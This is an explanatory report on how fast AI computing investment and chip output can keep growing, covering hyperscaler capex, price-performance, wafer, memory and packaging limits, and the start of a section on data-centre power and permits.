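# How long computing investment and IT output can keep growing fast, and what limits them

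## How fast computing is growing, and the arithmetic of a limit

Computing investment is spending on the chips, servers, buildings and power equipment used to store and process information. Since early 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, a few American companies have multiplied this spending to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to run them for customers, which the industry calls inference. These companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta, are called hyperscalers because they run computing at the largest scale.

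Computing can keep expanding only if factories make the processors and memory, builders and utilities provide data centres with electricity, customers want the computing, and someone finances it all until customers pay. A sector that grows faster than the economy also takes up a rising share of it, so its growth must eventually slow. How soon depends on the growth rate, which differs widely among the things people call "computing".

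### Money, machines and measured output

The plainest measure of this growth is capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four hyperscalers' combined capex for the third quarter of 2026 at a little over $210 billion, based on their accounts, which is 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In January their plans totalled about $640 billion. Microsoft has since cut its figure by $5 billion, citing late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers.

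Over a longer period, the growth rate is about 70 per cent a year. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives that rate for the period since GPT-4 and counts Oracle as a fifth hyperscaler. Fitzgerald's numbers imply about the same rate. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84 per cent of what the four firms spent in all of 2024. That puts the 2024 total at $250 billion, and reaching $730 billion two years later requires growth of 71 per cent a year.

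Forecasters have badly underestimated this growth. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on figures from Reuters. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. That would be a record, but the increase from $730 billion would be 37 per cent, about half the recent growth rate.

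Physical computing power has grown faster than investment in it. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, rates each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one Google TPU v7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter, measured this way, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

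Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, from which the company had booked no sales by July 2026. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, about two million H100-equivalents. Single quarters are noisy, and most of these shipment estimates have a 90 per cent interval that spans a factor of two.

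The figures so far are for new chips. The stock of all AI chips sold to date grew faster at first because so few existed before 2023. Epoch AI put its growth at 3.3-fold a year from 2022 in an earlier estimate, and at threefold in 2025 in another analysis. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock grew 2.6-fold. This slowdown needs no new cause, because if the amount added each year grows 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock must eventually settle at the same rate.

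Peak arithmetic is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. An AI agent keeps a long record of what it has done and adds a little at each step, so the size and speed of the memory and of the links between chips matter as much as raw operations. Measured by capacity to serve agents, the stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold over the year in which peak operations grew 2.6-fold. This estimate, explained in the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), assumes that each request draws on 262,000 tokens already in memory (a token is the unit of text that language models read and write, somewhat shorter than a word) and processes about 1,000 new ones. On these assumptions, the calculated capacity of Nvidia's GB300 is eight times that of the older H200, though in a check with the model Kimi K3 a GB300 delivered only about half of its calculated capacity.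 Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

National accounts adjust spending for price changes, so a better computer counts as more output only to the extent that the price index captures the improvement. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the government's first estimate that price-adjusted US business investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6 per cent. An annual rate shows how much investment would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year; within the quarter, computer investment rose about 8 per cent. The computer category includes ordinary office machines as well as AI servers. It counts purchases rather than production, and many of the machines and chips are imported. *GDP (Second Estimate)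 and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts growth in the whole economy that quarter at a revised annual rate of 4.3 per cent.

In late 2026, then, one could truthfully say that computing was growing by 37, 84 or 150 per cent a year.

### Splitting growth into spending and better chips

A simple identity connects the money to the machines:

*growth factor of compute = growth factor of spending × growth factor of price-performance*

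Compute means computing capacity. A growth factor is this year's value divided by last year's, so growth of 70 per cent is a factor of 1.7. Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI finds that price-performance for the average dollar spent on AI chips rose 45 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, or 49 per cent after removing inflation (with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66). Multiplying 1.70 by 1.45 gives 2.47, close to the observed 2.5.

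That match is so close partly by luck. Capex covers much besides chips. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter. Hyperscalers are also not the only buyers of chips.

A cleaner test uses spending on the chips themselves, which Epoch AI lists quarter by quarter. In constant 2025 dollars the entries add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending therefore tripled in the first step and grew by 63 per cent in the second. Price-performance did the reverse. It rose by 23 per cent for purchases in 2024 and by 91 per cent in 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation displaced the H100. The computing power bought each year went up by factors of about 3.8 and 3.1, similar numbers with different causes: in 2024 money did nearly all the work, and in 2025 better chips did more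 than half of it. (Counting newly installed H100-equivalents instead, Epoch AI puts the second factor at 2.7.)

If spending grew only as fast as GDP, at 5 per cent a year in current dollars, compute would still grow by a factor of 1.05 × 1.45, or about 52 per cent, a year. Its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to twenty. The capacity sold annually would rise about eightfold over five years, compared with nearly a hundredfold at the present pace.

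That remainder is uncertain, because price-performance improves in spurts. Between early 2023 and mid-2024 it improved by only 6 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, if spending grew only as fast as real GDP, at 2 per cent a year, compute would grow by about 8 per cent a year. New chip generations also cost a great deal to develop, and a market that grew no faster than GDP would probably pay for fewer of them. On the other hand, part of the price of most AI chips is Nvidia's profit margin, so thinner margins could give buyers a one-off gain without any technical progress. Google's TPU v6e, valued at what Google pays its suppliers, delivers about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025.

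### How long until computing takes a tenth of GDP

Let *s* be today's spending as a share of GDP, *g* the yearly growth of spending and *n* the yearly growth of nominal GDP, meaning GDP at current prices. After *t* years the share is *s* × ((1+*g*)/(1+*n*))^*t*. Setting this equal to some chosen share *S* and solving for the time gives

*t = ln(S/s) / ln((1+g)/(1+n))*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a starting share of 2.3 per cent, a target of 10 per cent, spending growth of 70 per cent and GDP growth of 5 per cent. The top line is ln(10/2.3) = 1.47, the bottom line is ln(1.70/1.05) = 0.48, and the answer is about three years.

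Current data barely change the starting point. The midpoint of the four firms' spending plans, $730 billion, is 2.3 per cent of an American GDP of about $32 trillion. Nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 5.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate in The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026), so the table below sets *n* at 5.6 per cent instead of 5. The most uncertain input is the growth of spending. The slowest case below uses 23 per cent a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for growth in the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment.

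| If spending grows | Rate per year | Starting share | Years to 10% of GDP, with GDP growing 5.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 84% | 2.6% (that quarter's spending, annualised) | 2.4 |
| on the trend since GPT-4 | 70% | 2.3% | 3.1 |
| as a trillion dollars in 2027 would imply | 37% | 2.3% | 5.6 |
| no faster than operating cash flow | 23% | 2.3% | 9.6 |

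Comparing these companies' spending with American GDP is imprecise, because part of the money goes abroad. Synergy Research Group, whose figures CIO Dive reported, found 55 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity in the United States, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent. Counting only the American part, at those proportions, lowers the starting share to between 1.3 and 1.7 per cent, and on the 70 per cent trend spending then reaches a tenth of GDP about a year later. The comparison also leaves out other builders, which makes the starting share too low. The five largest hyperscalers owned only 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Neither correction changes the date much, because the date depends on the logarithm of the starting share, and even halving that share adds only a year and a half.

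Ten per cent of GDP is an arbitrary threshold, but spending cannot exceed 100 per cent. On the 70 per cent trend, it would equal the whole of American GDP in just under eight years, so the trend has to break before the mid-2030s, and in practice well before. The formula cannot be used to predict whether chips, electricity, customers or credit will break it.

### How buyers respond to cheaper computing

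Spending grows or shrinks according to what buyers do as the price of computing falls, and economists describe their response with two numbers.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If an airline cuts its fares by 10 per cent and sells 15 per cent more tickets, the elasticity is about 1.5 and its revenue rises. If it sells only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is about 0.5 and its revenue falls. At recent rates of progress, the price of a unit of computing falls by nearly a third each year. If the elasticity were exactly 1 and nothing else changed, buyers would spend the same amount every year, and all growth in compute would come from better chips. For spending on computing to rise as a share of GDP, either the elasticity must be well above 1 or new uses must make people want more computing at any given price.

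The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one good or input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use the two when their relative price changes by one per cent. Many people switch to tea when coffee gets more expensive, and for them the elasticity between the two is above 1, which makes them substitutes. Cheaper paper filters do not let anyone brew with fewer coffee beans, so the elasticity between filters and beans is below 1 and they are complements. When one of two complements gets cheaper, it takes a smaller share of the budget, however much it has improved. The same could happen to computing if it only works alongside people, buildings and laboratories and cannot replace them.

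### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, before most of this money was spent, Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would allow AI training to keep growing until 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. The study covered electricity, chips, training data and latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a model and between chips. It largely left aside whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that further growth would cost.

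For each limit, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 from sources such as the published plans of chip foundries and the forecasts of utilities. For chips and for power spread over many sites, they assumed that one developer could gather only 10 to 40 per cent of the total. They then calculated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run of two to nine months could perform. The results are written in the form 2e29, which means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP.

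| Constraint | Supply available to one training run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents, central estimate 100 million | 1e29 to 5e30, central estimate 9e29 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
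| Latency | set by the minimum time for each pass through the model | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. These needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, though, the researchers expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. The researchers also expected American data centres to grow by 15 per cent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, with ordinary internet and cloud services using 60 of those and leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might put 26 per cent of that 30, about 8 gigawatts, into one run, which is only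 slightly more than the 6 gigawatts needed.

Epoch AI concluded from this that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by as much as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote rudimentary text. Power would probably be the first limit, followed by chip production.

The forecast of power supply for AI now looks too cautious. It had AI data centres in North America growing from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies about 6.5 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold worldwide by about that date would draw over 10 gigawatts on their own, and the buildings and equipment around them roughly double the load. If 72 per cent of that load is in the United States, it comes to about 14 gigawatts there. Some of those chips were still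 waiting for a place to run, but probably fewer than half, which would still leave the United States above the forecast.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, confirmed the main result that training compute could keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. A shortage of training data now looked surmountable because of machine-generated data, but the report added a turn in investor sentiment and tight regulation to chips and energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

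The compute used in frontier training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only for a time. Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier run occupied about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity in 2025, so that share can rise at most fortyfold. If the compute for a frontier run grows fivefold a year and total compute 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and reaches 100 per cent in a little over five years.

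When a training run first reaches 2e29 FLOP therefore depends heavily on how long spending keeps growing fast. The largest run in Epoch AI's published key findings is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5e26 FLOP, a 400th of that amount. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, it will reach 2e29 FLOP in spring 2029. If it can grow only as fast as quarterly sales of computing power are growing now, the date moves to the beginning of 2032. If spending only keeps up with GDP while chips continue to improve by 45 per cent a year, the date moves to late 2039.

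## Chip fabrication: wafers, memory and packaging

Hyperscalers can install only as many chips as factories deliver, however much they spend. An AI accelerator, the processor that does the arithmetic in an AI server, combines one or more logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. The logic dies do the calculations, and the HBM beside them supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. These parts come from different companies and factories, and the supply of the scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be made.

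### From silicon disc to server

Production starts with a lithography machine, which projects the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. In 2022, ASML aimed to be able to build 90 of them a year by 2025 or 2026; it sold 44 in 2024. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres. This area, called the reticle limit, is the maximum size of a single die.

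A shortage of lithography machines delays future factories more than it reduces today's output. The finance chief of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) said equipment was in tight supply in October 2026, according to 张's transcript of the company's investor call in *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC won't adopt ASML's next type of machine, High-NA, until 2030, so its growth this decade depends on getting more of the current machines.

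TSMC, a foundry (contract chipmaker), makes nearly all AI logic dies. It has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and finer, where "5-nanometre" is a name and no longer a measurement of anything on the chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip components divides TSMC's revenue from each generation by the estimated price of a wafer, then scales up the result to estimate world production. Its quarterly figures add up to 2.5 million wafers of these generations worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025.

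Output has kept rising since. TSMC's accounts imply that it shipped about 1.4 million such wafers in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than a year earlier. This estimate assumes that wafers still bring in 85 per cent of its revenue, that a 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000 and that other prices have not changed since 2025. If TSMC has raised its prices, the true increase is smaller.

The next step, advanced packaging, joins the logic dies to the memory. TSMC dominates this too, with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) that mounts both on a shared layer of very fine wiring. At the end of 2023 it could process 13,000–16,000 packaging wafers a month, according to industry reports that Epoch AI collected. That rose to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The reports give 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026, in line with the 100,000 in Counterpoint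 Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025). Average monthly capacity doubled in 2025 and grew by 58 per cent in 2026.

The number of packages grows more slowly than the number of packaging wafers, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the reticle limit, about 4,300 square millimetres each. By area, a wafer has room for 16, but fewer fit because rectangular packages leave unused space at the wafer's round edge. TSMC is developing packages nine and fourteen times the limit.

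HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix has 57 per cent of the market, according to Counterpoint figures in CNA's *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030*. Buyers spent about $18 billion on HBM in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, then build the accelerators into servers. They don't need lithography or the cleanest clean rooms, so they can add production lines much faster than a chipmaker can add a fab (a chip factory). Shortages of small parts can still delay production. An analyst on TSMC's October call described the lasers used in network links as scarce. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished and about eight weeks after packaging starts.

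In late 2026, memory and packaging are the tightest steps in AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. AI chip designers can therefore get more logic wafers by taking them from other products, but they can get more HBM and CoWoS packaging only if suppliers add capacity.

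### How many wafers a year of AI chips takes

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator shows how the share for logic comes about. It has two logic dies, each close to the reticle limit, at roughly 800 square millimetres. A standard formula for the number of dies on a round wafer is

*dies = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)*

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies at the edge. For 300 millimetres and 800 square millimetres the formula gives 88 − 24 = 64 dies.

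Some of these dies have defects, but designers rescue many by switching off the faulty part. It is reasonable to assume that 70 per cent are good enough to sell, which leaves 45 dies, enough for 22 accelerators. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell accelerators by October 2025, roughly the product's first year, according to the company disclosure that Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses to check its estimates. Those accelerators contain 6 million dies, which take about 133,000 wafers. The total would be about 158,000 wafers if the yield were 60 per cent, or 111,000 if it were 85 per cent.

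The world made about 3.6 million leading-edge wafers in the four quarters to September 2025, so Nvidia's flagship product used less than 4 per cent of them. Epoch AI's total of 12 per cent, or about 460,000 wafers for the year, also includes Nvidia's older chips, the other three designers' chips and the parts already in production for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) had earlier projected 688,000 wafers for all AI processors, which would be 18 per cent.

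### What AI can take from phones and PCs

Makers of AI chips can easily outbid other users of these wafers, so Epoch AI considers logic a softer constraint than memory or packaging. A 4-nanometre wafer costs about $18,500, so the logic silicon in one Blackwell costs a little over $800. That is about 3 per cent of the price of even an early H100, which was $25,000 according to Epoch AI's sales data. Doubling the price of wafers would therefore make little difference to an AI company, though it might lead a maker of cheap phones to cancel its order.

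TSMC is aiding the shift by converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving capacity between generations. In October it reported that higher component prices were hurting demand in price-sensitive consumer markets. This weaker demand leaves more wafers for AI.

AI's use of wafers can keep growing faster than total output for a few years. Computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, but each wafer yields somewhat more computing than before, so AI's wafer use is roughly doubling each year. If it doubled in 2026 while total output grew by 40 to 45 per cent, AI's share is now between a sixth and a fifth. If its use keeps doubling and total output grows by 30 per cent a year from here, that share will reach one half in early 2029.

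AI could hardly take much more than half. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphones brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue and what TSMC calls high-performance computing brought in 68 per cent. The latter includes PC processors, but also the ordinary processors and network chips that AI data centres need. AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors because they run programs and search files between calls to a model, and by July TSMC was rationing its capacity between these processors and AI accelerators. Once AI has taken most of the capacity that can be diverted from phones and PCs, its supply of logic chips can grow only as fast as TSMC and its rivals open new fabs.

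Many of the new plants will start operating in 2027 and 2028. TSMC's dates in the table come from its October call, and the memory makers' dates come from Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

| Company and site | Product | Planned start or completion |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan (Taiwan) | 3-nanometre logic | first half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | third quarter of 2027 |
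| SK Hynix, Cheongju (South Korea), $13 billion | HBM packaging and testing | end of 2027 |
| TSMC, Tainan, a further fab | 3-nanometre logic | first half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek (South Korea), P5 | ordinary memory and HBM | by 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima (Japan), $9.6 billion | HBM | 2028 |

TSMC also plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity during 2027. It announced the additional Tainan fab only in October 2026, so it can go from decision to production in about a year and a half where land, power and experienced crews are already available.

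### Why memory is short

HBM is an expensive form of DRAM, the ordinary memory technology. Manufacturers stack eight or more thin memory dies and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. These wires and the wide data connection take up area that could otherwise store bits. Stacking also wastes good silicon, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Micron told investors in 2024 that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area to make as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that it expected the ratio to rise with later generations.

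Making one more bit of HBM means making about three fewer bits of ordinary memory. Suppose HBM takes a fifth of all DRAM wafers and manufacturers switch another fifth to it. HBM output doubles, adding fewer than 7 units, while ordinary memory output falls by a quarter, from 80 units to 60. AI servers also need ordinary memory, so manufacturers cannot solve the problem by switching all their wafers to HBM.

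New wafer capacity would relieve both shortages, but slowly. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that adding it takes at least four to five years and that supply would fall more than 20 per cent short of demand. In June he announced that SK Hynix would double its wafer capacity within five years (James, 2026, *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*). That is growth of about 15 per cent a year, whereas the market for HBM nearly doubled in 2025.

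Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK Hynix, expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030. 赵 reports in *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底，之后需求也无需担心* that Kwak gave his reasons in August at the site of a new packaging plant in Indiana. He conceded that nobody can know the date but saw no clear sign of a downturn. AI is also turning memory from a standard product into one partly or wholly tailored to each customer. Supply then follows specific orders, and Kwak expects the next slump to be milder than earlier ones.

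The argument about tailored memory supports his forecast of a mild slump better than his forecast of a long shortage. Building times matter more for how long the shortage lasts. SK Hynix also profits when customers expect a shortage, because they sign long contracts at high prices. The company repeated its forecast in October, when it had already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in long-term agreements, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). The shortage could end sooner if demand for AI weakened or if Samsung and Micron expanded faster than they have announced.

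### Why suppliers build less than customers ask for

SK Hynix does not lack money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won ($78.3 billion), a company record (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). That is more than three times the 30.2 trillion won it invested in all of 2025. It plans to invest far more in 2026 than in 2025, but the economics of a fab still make it hesitate to build everything its customers ask for.

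If a fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, the charge is $4 billion a year. Suppose the fab earns $8 billion a year before that charge when running full, for a profit of $4 billion, and loses $4 billion a year when idle. If these are the only two outcomes, the owner should build only when the chance of running full is above one half. A customer that forecasts its needs without committing to buy risks nothing, so it may as well ask for too much, especially in a shortage, when it expects to receive only part of what it orders.

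If the customer signs a contract to pay $2 billion a year even if it takes no chips, the owner's loss in a slump falls to $2 billion, and building makes sense if the chance of avoiding a slump is above one third. A nonrefundable prepayment has the same effect. SK Hynix's long-term agreements may work like this, depending on how firmly they bind the buyers. Nvidia also carries some of the risk. In January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, and part of this was probably HBM bought ahead of need.

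Market power also makes suppliers cautious about adding capacity. TSMC has about nine tenths of the market for leading-edge logic chips, so it faces little competition in the short run, and some of the benefit of extra capacity would go to its customers through lower prices. But TSMC's managers talk as if they worry about having too little capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the company did not want to leave business to others. In July TSMC had even welcomed Intel's rival packaging process, EMIB-T, because it would keep a packaging shortage from delaying TSMC's own wafers, as 魏 reported in *〈台積電法說〉二度上調全年展望、加碼美國投資 九大重點一文看懂* (2026).

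TSMC is increasing its investment, but cautiously. In July it raised its planned capex for 2026 by nearly $10 billion, to between $60 billion and $64 billion, though part of the increase pays for more expensive equipment and construction and adds no capacity. It also promised another $100 billion of investment in the United States, enough for about four fabs, but set no fixed timetable. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent but left its planned capex unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

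The company nevertheless has about 20 fabs under construction or being fitted out, compared with four or five at a time in the past. Analysts on average expect it to invest $75 billion in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. These forecasts imply growth of 21 to 45 per cent from the midpoint of its 2026 plan, well below the 70 per cent annual growth in hyperscalers' spending.

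TSMC discusses demand with its customers and their customers before it commits to a fab. It now also sends staff to American data centres to check construction progress and whether the sites will have electricity. Wei said in October that the reports so far were good.

### More computing from each wafer and each dollar

Supplies of silicon and memory would matter less if each generation of chips got much more arithmetic out of them, but Nvidia's Blackwell generation got only slightly more. By Nvidia's published specifications, a Blackwell B200 does about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, but it has two large dies where the H100 has one. The gain per die, and so roughly per wafer, was only 15 to 25 per cent over about two years. TSMC makes both chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, so smaller transistors contributed little.

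Transistors are no longer shrinking fast. TSMC's published figures for a typical mix of circuits show that its 3-nanometre process fits about 30 per cent more transistors into a given area than its 5-nanometre process, and that its 2-nanometre process fits about 15 per cent more than the 3-nanometre one. Nvidia's Rubin chips move to 3 nanometres, and the company advertises a gain in peak arithmetic speed much larger than the gain in density. Most of it must come from design, for example from devoting more of the die to low-precision arithmetic.

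Wafers have become more expensive. Epoch AI's central estimates are about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometre one, so moving from 5 to 3 nanometres increased the number of transistors per dollar by about 14 per cent. If a 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000, moving from 3 to 2 nanometres will reduce that number by 23 per cent. The newer transistors still use less electricity, and operators of data centres with limited power may pay extra for that alone.

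Price-performance has nevertheless improved quickly, by 91 per cent in 2025 on the Epoch AI figures given earlier. Cheaper components explain less than half of this improvement. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the components of AI chips rose by a factor of 2.4, from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. The computing power that buyers obtained rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1. The components for a given amount of computing power therefore became 13 to 24 per cent cheaper, while the price buyers paid for that computing power fell by nearly half.

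Most of the remaining fall came from lower mark-ups. Components made up about 18 per cent of what buyers paid for AI chips in 2024 and 27 per cent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the component figures are based on when chips were produced and the sales figures on when they were sold. Once mark-ups stop shrinking, price-performance would improve by 15 to 31 per cent a year if component costs kept falling at the 2025 rate, well below the recent average of 45 per cent. Higher memory prices could slow the improvement further, since memory's share of component spending rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

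Custom chips are one cause of the thinner mark-ups. Google's TPUs, for example, cost it far less than equivalent Nvidia chips. The TPU computing power that Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because it shipped more chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips more than tripled from a year earlier to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, and its chief executive thinks its AI business may double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Competition can lower Nvidia's prices even before customers switch to rival chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that OpenAI saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs, though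 it had not yet installed any.

Custom chips let a given budget buy more computing, but they do little to increase the total number of accelerators. A TPU needs TSMC wafers, advanced packaging and HBM, just as a Blackwell GPU does, so while those are scarce, making more TPUs largely means making fewer other chips.

### How fast chip output can grow to 2030

Memory and packaging are the tightest steps, so yearly growth in chip output is roughly the growth in their supply to AI multiplied by the growth in computing power that designers get from each unit of either. Only estimates are available for these two growth rates.

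The middle case below assumes that worldwide DRAM wafer capacity grows by 15 per cent a year, the rate SK Hynix plans for its own capacity, and that HBM's share of those wafers doubles by 2030, perhaps from a fifth to two fifths. The supply of HBM then grows by about 35 per cent a year. If each wafer also stores 10 per cent more every year, growth reaches 50 per cent. If memory makers stop shifting wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, growth falls to about 20 per cent. Packaging grew by 58 per cent in 2026 and its growth is slowing, but it will probably keep up with memory because a packaging plant is simpler to build than a fab.

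Recent history is the best guide to computing power per unit. Computing power sold grew 30 to 50 per cent faster than packaging capacity in 2025 and nearly 60 per cent faster in 2026, although some of that may reflect packaging outside TSMC. It also grew 40 to 60 per cent faster than spending on HBM in 2025. Designers can raise peak arithmetic further by mounting less memory beside each die, but this makes the chips less suitable for AI agents.

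| Case | Growth in memory and packaging for AI | Growth in computing per unit of both | Growth in chip output per year | Output in 2030 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 25% | 50% | 5 times |
| Middle | 35% | 40% | 89% | 13 times |
| Fast | 50% | 50% | 125% | 26 times |
| Present pace | | | 150% | 39 times |

A commercial forecast from early 2026 fits the lower half of this range. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecasts that the number of AI processors and accelerators will grow by 18 per cent a year to 2030. If chips also became 25 to 50 per cent more powerful each year, the output of computing power would grow by 48 to 77 per cent a year. But the forecast predates Broadcom's tripled sales and TSMC's latest expansion, and forecasts for this industry have so far been too low.

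A reasonable range for growth in chip output, measured in H100-equivalents, is therefore 50 to 125 per cent a year, with the most likely rate somewhat below a doubling. Growth will be uneven. Rubin could keep it at or above the present pace in 2027, in which case the slowdown would come in later years. Before 2030, the fast case would also use up the chip-making capacity that AI can take from phones and PCs, so it requires TSMC to open logic fabs faster than it has announced. All three cases assume that demand holds up and that people, not robots or AI systems, keep building the fabs.

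## Electricity and data-centre construction

An AI chip needs a building, cooling and a steady supply of electricity to run. Developers can put up a building faster than utilities can extend the grid, so a data centre's opening date often depends on when it can get electricity.

### What a site needs before it can run

A developer starts by securing land and permits. American permits cover zoning, water run-off from the construction site and air pollution from any generators. They usually take months, but governments can stop granting them. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

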